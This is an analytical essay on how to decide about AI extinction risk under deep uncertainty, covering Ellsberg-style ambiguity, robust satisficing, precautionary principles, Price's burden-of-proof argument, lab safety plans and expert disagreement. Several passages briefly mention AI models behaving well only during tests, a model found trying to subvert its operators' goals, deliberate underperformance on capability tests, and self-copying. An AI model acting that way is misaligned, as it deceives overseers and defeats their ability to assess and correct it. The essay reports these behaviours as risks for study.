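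Governments face this problem with new diseases. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) begins with the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when the British government had to decide whether to spend 1.2 billion pounds, 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population. It could have bought a limited supply for much less. Rowe and Voorhoeve argue that aversion to such uncertainty is permissible, and they combine it with a concern for equality, both in people's prospects and in how their lives turn out. Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, extends the approach to climate change and concludes that policymakers have especially strong reasons to guard against misfortune. Voorhoeve explains that the uncertainty there is severe because climate models are very sensitive to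 choices about their equations and parameters, and because scientists disagree about some of the causes. Specialists in AI disagree in much the same way, and they have less data.

Concern for equality can conflict with aversion to unknown odds. Suppose the survival of two patients depends on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One treatment saves the first patient if the ball is black and the second if it is yellow. Neither patient knows her own odds, but the chance that exactly one survives is known to be two in three. Another treatment saves both patients, but only if the ball is black. It treats them equally, but nobody knows the chance that anyone will survive. Extinction resembles the second treatment, since everybody shares the same fate and no group's good luck can offset another's bad luck.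 Equality of outcome is therefore no reason to fear extinction in particular, and the case for caution has to rest on aversion to unknown odds and on the lack of consent.

Some philosophers think that aversion to uncertainty has no place in such decisions. Richard Bradley's *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* asks how an impartial observer should compare policies that affect many people. Using only conditions of rationality and sympathy that he considers very weak, Bradley derives that the observer must be neutral towards uncertainty. But the same conditions rule out any differences in what is good for different people, so a defender of caution might reply that they are stronger than they look. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2020) uses a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment to challenge the core principle of Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory.

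The guide's clients object that she is choosing for them based on an attitude they don't share. Bradley's result doesn't answer this objection, which doesn't depend on what an ideal observer would think of the total. Eight billion people are in a similar position towards AI developers. This shows that a developer needs a better reason to go ahead when the odds are unknown, but not that she must follow maxmin, which would make the decision depend entirely on the most pessimistic credible estimate.

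### Refusing free information

Ellsberg's choices look reasonable one at a time, but critics say they don't in combination. Raiffa proposed tossing a fair coin to decide between bets. In the first plan, you get bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails. In the second, you get bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Most people prefer each bet in the first plan to its counterpart in the second. But whatever colour the ball is, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both have a 50% chance of winning. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem, and that people may care about the difference between two bets without caring about the difference between the two plans.

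In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of an article published the next year, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) focus on choices over time. They borrow a standard of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a decision is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after hearing it explained, without learning any new facts. They argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed by the consequences.

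Suppose someone who follows maxmin prefers bet 4 (black or yellow) to bet 3 (red or yellow), as most people do. Before she chooses, she will hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. Otherwise, bet 4 becomes a bet on black and bet 3 a bet on red. The chance of red is then somewhere between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds, so under maxmin she switches to bet 3, even though she had planned to take bet 4.

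A dealer can exploit this. He offers her bet 3 for free, or, for a dollar, he will tell her whether the ball is yellow and then let her choose between bets 3 and 4. She pays the dollar because she intends to take bet 4. If the ball is not yellow, she switches to bet 3, and if it is yellow, the two bets pay the same. Either way she is a dollar worse off than if she had accepted bet 3 at the start.

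If she foresees the switch, she can avoid the loss by refusing to hear about the ball, but then she turns down free information. The same thing can happen with AI. In the earlier example, experts agree that a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous but interpret a test of it in opposite ways. Whether the system passes or fails, the range afterwards is 1% to 8.7%. If success is worth 1 and disaster is worth −13, proceeding breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 7%. Before the test, proceeding is worth 0.30. After either result, its worst-case value is −0.21, so a developer who follows maxmin will stop. Knowing this in advance, she would pay to have the test cancelled, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to make people careful.

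Defenders have offered two solutions, but neither satisfies Al-Najjar and Weinstein. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi recommends planning ahead. People who do this will avoid paying the dealer, and if they also avoid some information, they resemble a smoker who throws away his cigarettes because he knows he will be tempted. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the smoker can't argue himself out of a craving, but a person can change how she handles uncertainty once she notices that it makes her fear information.

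Eran Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how people learn. After the news about the ball, a person drops whichever probabilities would make her abandon her plan. She then never switches, but her beliefs depend on what she had planned. In one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, translated to Ellsberg's urn with prizes of 10 dollars, her choice between black and red depends only on whether she has already spent 3 dollars to make yellow win as well. If she has paid and hears that the ball isn't yellow, she puts the chance of black between one third and two thirds and bets on black. If she hasn't paid, she puts it between 0 and two thirds after the same news and bets on red.

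Etner, Jeleva and Tallon report in *Decision theory under uncertainty* (2009) that several prominent researchers published replies that year. One reply was that people may still find it appealing, on reflection, to take ambiguity into account. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the standard theory also has a gap, because it doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable. This matters for AI because someone who avoids all these paradoxes by arbitrarily picking a probability of 0.5% is consistent but may still be wrong.

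Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit carried over from ordinary life. A stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have arranged them in his own favour, so suspicion makes sense, and people stay suspicious in experiments where nobody has rigged the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider ambiguity aversion rational when somebody really can manipulate the odds. A regulator who relies on a company to choose which tests to run and which results to publish therefore has a reason to lean towards the worse end of the range. A developer deciding alone on her own complete records doesn't have that reason, though she might if the system itself could behave well only during tests.

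### Doing acceptably across the range

Researchers at RAND developed another approach to long-term policy, called robust decision-making. They simulate many possible futures on a computer and look for the policy that performs acceptably well in as many of them as possible, a rule known as *robust satisficing*. In 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. They found that the combination was preferable when there was at least a moderate probability both of high climate damages and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how technologies spread.

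Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the advantage of robust satisficing over maxmin and Hurwicz's rule, which depend only on the extremes of the range. If two policies do equally well at both ends but one does much better in between, neither maxmin nor Hurwicz's rule favours the better one. Robust satisficing favours it if the difference affects whether the results are acceptable.

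In the 1-against-100 example, suppose an option is acceptable if its average value is at least zero. Stopping is then acceptable across the whole range from 0.1% to 3%. Proceeding is acceptable only below 0.99%, which covers 31% of the range, so the developer should stop. But if an option must average at least 0.2 to be acceptable, stopping is never acceptable, while proceeding is acceptable on 24% of the range. The developer should then proceed, even though proceeding loses on average over most of the range.

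Mogensen and Thorstad worry mainly about what "most of the range" means. Proceeding breaks even or better on 31% of the range if it is measured in percentage points, but on 67% if it is measured by ratios, so that going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 1% to 2%. Choosing a measure looks very much like saying how likely each part of the range is. Anyone who can do that can average the probabilities into a single number, as with the bag of balls, and no longer needs a special rule.

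They suggest a possible answer. If no probability in the set is uniquely correct, a measure of the set's size isn't a probability of being correct. But they doubt this will persuade people, partly because researchers in the field often say that the true probabilities are "unknown", which implies that true probabilities exist. The answer also fails when the method counts possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

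Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable option instead of choosing the one that is best on the largest part of the range. They compare the probabilities in the range to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions that get 30% each, taxes alone win with 40%. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, the split does not make the combined policy lose. This favours satisficing, because anyone can divide a policy such as "proceed with safeguards" into as many versions as they like. But Mogensen and Thorstad admit that some other voting method might be better still. We also cannot settle the question by looking at results yet, because the long-term policies people have chosen this way have not had time to succeed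 or fail.

Researchers who use robust satisficing usually judge a policy by how far it falls short of the best one available. For catastrophes, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. A fixed standard for AI might be a probability of extinction below 1%. The method would then select whichever option stays below 1% across the largest part of the range. Of the five invented experts, only the one whose estimate is 0.1% would find proceeding acceptable. Four more experts with the same estimate would make that a majority, five out of nine, without adding any evidence.

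## Applying a precautionary principle

Under a precautionary principle, protective action doesn't have to wait until the probability of a danger is established. A sceptical majority is therefore not enough to dismiss the danger of extinction, and the decision shouldn't depend on how many sceptics happen to be on the panel.

Every precautionary principle specifies how bad a possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what should then be done. Suppose a town learns that an old factory may be leaking solvent into its reservoir, but the readings are few and contradictory, and a proper survey would take a year. One unusual reading might justify more tests but not closing the reservoir. People who argue about "the" principle often have different versions in mind.

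### How much evidence each version requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They can still delay a measure they judge too expensive or ineffective.

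*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) also quotes a much stricter rule from the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which an activity should not proceed if people don't fully understand its potential adverse effects. Read literally, this rule would have stopped most major new technologies, because nobody fully understood their effects beforehand.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a core precautionary principle that lies between these two. It requires people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, when three conditions hold. Gardiner took these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner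 added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster someone can describe.

AI extinction seems to meet most of these conditions, but whether it meets the one about gains is doubtful. A patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might achieve, so she could accept Gardiner's principle and deny that it applies here. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly. It argues that precautionary practices in navigation fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that these practices can't be ranked as stronger or weaker than one another.

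The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of strong precautionary principles, but he accepts one for catastrophes. As Druzin and colleagues report, his Anti-Catastrophe Principle covers potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It allows regulators to insist on a large margin of safety, as long as they choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, focuses on the response to a risk. In a 2015 book, he requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it doesn't also rule it out, and efficient if no cheaper precaution would work as well.

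Gardiner's and Sunstein's versions apply only where reliable probabilities are missing, so someone who trusts the panel's average of 23.2% can't use them. Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution. Risk-avoidance means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. On her view, someone who is sure that the risk is 1% could still take precautions that weighting outcomes by their probabilities alone wouldn't support.

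### Price's burden-of-proof argument

Before deciding what to do about a danger, people have to decide whether they can ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The judges in *Hall* used similar reasoning about the skier, but Price also draws a conclusion about who has to prove what.

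Price starts from the fact that people who assess dangers can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one could kill them. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both require stronger evidence for the conclusion that would do more damage if it were wrong.

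If AI could cause extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who dismiss the danger. With a threshold of 0.1%, someone raising the alarm has to show only that the chance of extinction is higher than that, while someone dismissing the danger has to show that humanity has at least a 99.9% chance of surviving.

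Experts seldom have grounds for that much confidence, and Price asks whether those who dismiss a risk have allowed for being wrong. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 2% chance that her reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.21%, which is 21 times her estimate.

Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. He replies that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty required. He also sees no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

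His historical example is the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, the forecast was below freezing. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued for hours that the cold could cause the booster rockets' elastic seals, called O-rings, to fail. Boisjoly had warned his managers about the seals in a memo six months earlier. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but its managers overruled the engineers after a NASA official asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. In effect, NASA had made the engineers prove that the launch was dangerous, when it should have made the managers show that it was safe.

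NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. These figures differ by a factor of 1,000, slightly more than the highest and lowest estimates on the illustrative panel do. The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure was right, and about 39% if the engineers' was.

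We know this only because the shuttle kept flying, and nobody could check an estimate of human extinction in the same way. Price also acknowledges that Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, while leading AI researchers disagree about whether there is a danger at all. People remember Challenger because the warning came true, so we can't learn from it how many equally confident warnings were wrong. Price can accept many false alarms, as emergency rooms do, but only if the precautions aren't too burdensome, and halting AI research for ten years is a much greater burden than waiting for a warmer day to launch.

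His argument is therefore strongest as a reason to call the risk substantial and to demand a justification from anyone who takes it. It doesn't show that a jury should convict, because the prosecutor has the burden of proof in a criminal trial, for the reason Douglas gives. A regulator deciding whether to license a new system could put the burden on the developer instead.

### What laboratories' safety plans leave out

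If developers have the burden of proof, their published safety plans are the obvious place to look for the proof. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined plans that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the plans stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place or described a process for assigning probabilities to the risks.

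Collman and colleagues compare developing AI to crossing a minefield, where you need to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and also avoid the ones you can't yet detect. They found that most of the plans attempted the first task, but the last was largely missing. Anthropic's policy, for example, promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could reasonably leave out a danger after showing that the probability of harm was below some figure, but not because it didn't understand the danger.

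A danger that a risk plan omits can matter more than all the dangers it lists. Suppose a company identifies ten dangers and reduces the probability of each to 1 in 10,000, so that their combined probability is at most 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance of a disaster that nobody listed, the total risk is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from that disaster.

They want companies to estimate the total risk even if part of the estimate is a guess, and they note that NASA now often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt. Grossi's objection to numbers for unknown possibilities applies here too. A company that wrote "2%" for dangers nobody has thought of would have no good argument against 0.2% or 20%. But it would also have no grounds for treating those dangers as negligible, and Price's rule requires such grounds.

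The word "confidence" in their title needs care. Collman and colleagues write in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they already believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Missing numbers in a public document don't prove that the company's staff feel safe. Hubinger, for example, put the risk at over 10% while working at Anthropic. The companies have also revised their plans since this review. The review does show that a reader of the earlier plans couldn't have found the developers' case for thinking the total risk small.

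### International law and the Pfizer case

Governments might have to demand that case. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks they accept but can't quantify, and threats whose existence they dispute. Druzin and colleagues put AI extinction in the last group and think precaution is especially important there, because conclusive proof might come too late. Vanuatu's ambassador made the same point ("The proof, we fear, will kill us") on behalf of small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations.

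They first claim that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health and technology, and is now a general principle of international law. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring deep-seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a much lower standard than proof.

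The second part relies on the human right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died yet. In 2022 it considered a complaint against Australia about rising seas that might threaten lives in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The case supports this less strongly than they suggest, because the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly on the ground that Australia still had time to act.

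Whether precaution is a general principle is also disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Judges have not adopted Price's view of the burden of proof either. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to hold that a precautionary approach reverses the burden. Druzin and colleagues admit that reversal lacks sufficient international support, but argue it would make sense for AI because developers have most of the relevant information. Even if they are right about all of this, the duties fall on states and not directly on companies.

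A more modest reading, with firmer legal support, is that precaution permits governments to act but doesn't require them to. In trade disputes about asbestos and hormone-treated beef, WTO judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. By analogy, a government that restricted AI training because of the 20% expert's analysis wouldn't have to show that most specialists agreed with her.

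European judges do require some minimum evidence, however. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the drug company Pfizer challenged a European ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed, which officials had imposed because they feared that antibiotic resistance could pass from animals to humans. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's case summary. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's decisions, the judges held that regulators don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture. Regulators must first assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

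An AI company could argue that extinction is this kind of conjecture because nobody has observed a system capable of causing it, but there is evidence for some of the steps that could lead there. Collman and colleagues mention an experiment in which Anthropic found one of its models trying to subvert its operators' goals. This behavior is far from causing extinction, and a court would want to know how one might lead to the other. Still, the European regulators did not have to wait until the antibiotic had harmed people, and a regulator who set out the steps and the evidence for each would have a good argument that the risk is more than hypothetical.

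Under the *Pfizer* standard, regulators must also assess a risk's probability before they take precautionary action, though the assessment can be rough and contested.

### Peterson's inconsistency results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a precautionary principle, once stated exactly, contradicts other rules that reasonable people accept. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves stronger versions of his results. The first concerns a strict principle with two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, we must not choose it. If both are equally likely to, neither is ruled out. Consider two plans for developing AI:

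| Outcome | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 4% |
| A billion deaths | 4% | 1% |
| No catastrophe | 95% | 95% |

Each plan has a 5% chance of catastrophe, so under the strict principle both are acceptable. But nearly everyone accepts that, other things being equal, it is better for the worse outcome to be less likely. Plan A is Plan B with the chances of the two disasters swapped, so by this second principle only Plan A is acceptable. The two principles therefore contradict each other about Plan B.

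The contradiction comes from the clause about equal chances, and Stewart concedes that a supporter of precaution might drop it. The supporter would lose very little by doing so, because she can avoid the more dangerous option when there is one and use other considerations to break ties.

Peterson's second result is harder to avoid because it uses a much weaker principle. Under this principle, we must reject the option that is more likely to end in catastrophe only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither has a negligible probability, and the difference between their probabilities is large enough. The principle conflicts with the idea that a big enough benefit can sometimes make up for an increase in danger.

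Suppose a man in severe chronic pain can choose between two operations:

| Outcome | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% | 2% |
| Cure | 20% | 95% |
| Continued pain | 79% | 3% |

If an extra percentage point is a large enough difference, the principle forbids the second operation, but many patients would reasonably choose it. One such case is enough for Stewart's proof, because the principle implies that choosing the more dangerous option under these conditions is never acceptable.

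Critics thought the results might not apply to the cases where people most want to use precaution. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson assumed too much about what people can compare, since we often can't say which of two events is more likely or which of two outcomes is better. Stewart drops the assumption that we can always make these comparisons. He handles deep uncertainty by allowing a set of probability assignments and treating one event as more likely than another only if it is more likely under all of them. The five invented experts disagree enormously about the risk of extinction, but all of them might think that a year of safety work would lower it. That agreement is enough for the principle to apply, so the contradiction follows.

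Stewart deals with values that people can't compare by recording only which options are acceptable in a given choice, without ranking them. The patient might find both operations acceptable without thinking them equally good, perhaps because he can't weigh relief from pain against a risk to his life. The result still holds, because the principle rules out the second operation. This approach also answers Steel's objection that it is arbitrary to say exactly how much benefit would offset a given increase in danger, since Stewart doesn't need an exact amount.

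A supporter of precaution could reply that extinction is different from one man's death, and that no benefit could make up for a higher chance of extinction. That view would be consistent but extremely demanding. If one plan had a 1% risk of extinction and another had a 2% risk, she would have to choose the first even if it left billions in poverty for centuries.

The results are less of a problem for a precautionary test of whether a risk is substantial, because benefits are considered separately, when judging whether the risk is justified. The second operation carries a substantial risk of death, but the patient may still be right to have it. Peterson and Stewart show that a precautionary principle can't be the only decision rule if trade-offs are ever acceptable.

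Stewart suggests using trade-offs and precaution one after the other. We first keep only the options that are best on at least one probability in the range, and then choose the one with the highest worst-case average. Take the earlier example in which success gains 1 and catastrophe loses 100. Going ahead is best according to the expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and stopping is best according to the other four, so both options remain. We then choose stopping, because its worst case is much better. Paul Bartha and his co-authors put precaution first, so that we avoid catastrophe as far as possible and only then consider benefits.

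### The risks of waiting

A precautionary principle can also count against precautionary measures. Sunstein's best-known objection to strong versions of the principle is that they forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk. Druzin and colleagues discuss a related argument about AI by the legal scholar John McGinnis. He thinks that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, whereas there is no consensus that it threatens our existence. He therefore thinks governments should wait to act until they know more. Delaying AI would also leave other dangers in place, such as pandemics that it might help prevent.

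Druzin and colleagues answer that international law calls for *cost-effective* measures, which is different from requiring a measure's benefits to exceed its costs. They are right about the wording, but this doesn't fully answer McGinnis, because the cheapest way to reduce a risk may still cost more than the reduction is worth. Their other reply, that waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, is better, because McGinnis's advice works only if regulators learn what they need to know before the dangerous system arrives.

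The philosopher Neil Manson took the objection further in 2002. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require action, we can always imagine that the action itself leads to catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might start a nuclear war between a country that enforces it and one that breaks it. Steel's consistency requirement, under which whoever proposes the ban must judge both dangers by the same standard of evidence, is a good answer. If any coherent story is enough, the principle rules out both advanced AI and the ban. If the standard is a worked-out model with some evidence behind it, the danger from AI may qualify while the story about the war doesn't, but supporters of a ban have to check this.

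When both dangers qualify, decision-makers must compare their sizes. Suppose that other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that powerful AI would halve it. Delaying AI by ten years then adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk. The delay lowers the total risk of extinction if safety research during that decade would reduce the risk from AI from 5% to 4%, but raises it if the research would reduce the risk from AI only to 4.8%.

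How much the research has to achieve depends on which expert is right. To make up for the extra 0.5 percentage points of risk from the delay, it would have to remove a tenth of the AI risk if the 5% expert is right, and half if the 1% expert is right. If the 90% expert is right, removing less than a hundredth would be enough. If the 0.1% expert is right, even perfectly safe AI wouldn't make up for the delay. When there are risks of extinction on both sides, we still have to choose a probability to apply a precautionary principle.

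### Uncertainty about the threshold

A precautionary principle may depend on a probability even when the danger is only on one side. McClelland makes this objection in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) about a different problem, whether AI systems might be able to suffer. Some philosophers recommend taking precautions to protect any system with a significant probability of being sentient, and McClelland points out that this requires a threshold. Jonathan Birch, who defends the approach, declines to give a number and asks whether the chance is one that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". But estimates of AI sentience have such wide margins of error that we often can't tell which side of any threshold a system is on, and so can't confidently apply the principle.

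A rule against building systems whose consciousness is uncertain doesn't help, because people disagree about which systems those are. Some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, while others think it is an open question. People could disagree in the same way about which systems are covered by a rule against building AI that "might" cause extinction.

For extinction risks, Price's burden of proof offers a partial answer. A regulator who can't tell whether a risk is above the threshold can treat it as substantial until the developer shows otherwise. On its own, that rule would cover almost every new technology, so she also needs something like the *Pfizer* requirement that the danger be more than hypothetical. People will still disagree about whether there is evidence for particular steps towards a catastrophe, but a court is better able to examine that evidence than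 a bare estimate of 0.1% or 90%.

McClelland's own solution is to replace the unanswerable question with one that researchers can investigate. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience in sharks without knowing whether they are conscious. In the same way, he suggests finding out whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. A regulator concerned about extinction could similarly ask whether a system has the abilities it would need to kill everyone, such as copying itself to other computers or carrying out long plans unnoticed. If it clearly lacks them, its aims don't matter. But Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows only the least a system can do. A capable model may deliberately perform badly, so a poor result is reassuring only for systems too weak to hide their abilities.

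## Treating expert disagreement itself as enough

A court can examine the evidence for each step towards a catastrophe, but a minister or an ordinary citizen may not be able to follow that evidence. On one view, they don't need to. If informed people disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, an outsider can't be sure the pessimists are wrong. When the possible harm is extinction, that doubt may be enough to make the risk substantial.

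### How far a small weight goes

Let *w* be the weight an outsider gives to an expert, meaning her credence that the expert has the right model, and let *p* be that expert's estimate. Her own probability of extinction is then

$$P(D) = w\,p + (1-w)\,q \;\geq\; w\,p$$

where *q* is the probability of extinction if the expert's model is wrong. Since *q* can't be negative, her probability is at least *w* times *p*. If she gives the panel's 90% expert a weight of 2%, she has to put the risk at 1.8% or more, even if she is certain that everyone is safe on any other model. To get below 1%, she would have to cut the weight to about 1.1%. To get below one in a million, she would have to cut it to about one in a million.

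This is only a lower limit, so she doesn't have to decide how far to trust the other four experts, as she would if she averaged the panel. Extra sceptics make no difference unless they give her a reason to trust the 90% expert less. Likewise, a 2% weight on the expert who says 0.1% means that humanity has at least about a 2% chance of surviving, but nobody proposes a threshold so high that this would matter.

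Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A qualified expert puts the probability of extinction at 90%.
2. No informed outsider may give that expert a weight below 2%.
3. So every informed outsider must put the probability at 1.8% or more.
4. The threshold for extinction is below 1.8%.
5. So the risk is substantial.

The arithmetic in the third step is correct, and *Hall* gives some support to a low threshold. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Nobody has measured the 2% used there, so anyone who uses it has to defend it. The figure sounds modest because few people would claim to be more than 98% sure about a field that isn't their own.

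Real experts disagree about as widely as the panel does. The writer Richard Hanania describes a 2022 survey in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Outsiders can usually trust a consensus, he writes, but here "the field can't agree on anything". In a survey he dates to December 2024, a quarter of researchers gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. An outsider who gave that quarter a combined weight of only 4% would still arrive at a probability of at least 1%, though that figure covers extreme disempowerment as well as extinction.

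One of Hanania's readers adds that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict AI. If an expert puts the risk at 1% because she expects a ban, a government can't use her figure to judge how dangerous AI would be without one.

### Particle colliders and the chance of a mistake

Experts can also be wrong when they agree. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives the probability *if her argument is sound*. Let *r* be the risk she calculates, *f* the chance that her argument is flawed, and *s* the chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

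$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

Suppose a report gives the risk as one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so you think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and only a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw times the chance of disaster given a flaw sets a lower limit on the risk, just as *w* times *p* does for the pessimistic expert.

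Serious mistakes happen more often than one time in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

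Their main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put that risk below 2 in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. But the calculation took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

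The safety case had a gap, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005: the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. Ord and colleagues asked what it would take to rely on such a figure. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster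 given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that. They asked for further analysis before anyone treated the safety report as final.

Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. This answers the possible objection that a mistake could just as well mean the danger is smaller than calculated. With a calculated risk of 10%, the same small chance of error hardly changes the result. Their argument therefore applies to people who are very confident that AI is safe, such as LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, but has little bearing on the expert on the panel who gave 5%.

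The correction also doesn't make colliders a substantial risk at a threshold of 1%, or even 0.1%, since one in a million is far below both. The risk reaches 1% only if a flaw is fairly likely and disaster is fairly likely given a flaw. AI comes closer to meeting both conditions. The sceptics' arguments rest on judgments about how AI will develop, which are much easier to get wrong than calculations from well-tested physics. The pessimists have also described in some detail how a disaster could happen if the sceptics are mistaken. With a 10% chance that a sceptic's argument is flawed and a 20% chance of extinction if it is, the risk is at least 2%.

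### The humble cosmologist

The small-weight argument may prove too much. In an unfinished post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, the blogger titotal imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. The cosmologist says he has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he says the probability could be anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1, and gives a 1% chance to each of the hundred factor-of-ten bands in that range. The resulting headline is that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

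The journalist's arithmetic is right. The average of the cosmologist's distribution is 0.43%, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 1% probability he gave to the highest band, between 10% and 100%. His median was 10⁻⁵⁰. titotal then imagines being offered a machine that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. Going by the average, titotal should switch it on, but wouldn't, and thinks this method favours dangers that nobody can disprove.

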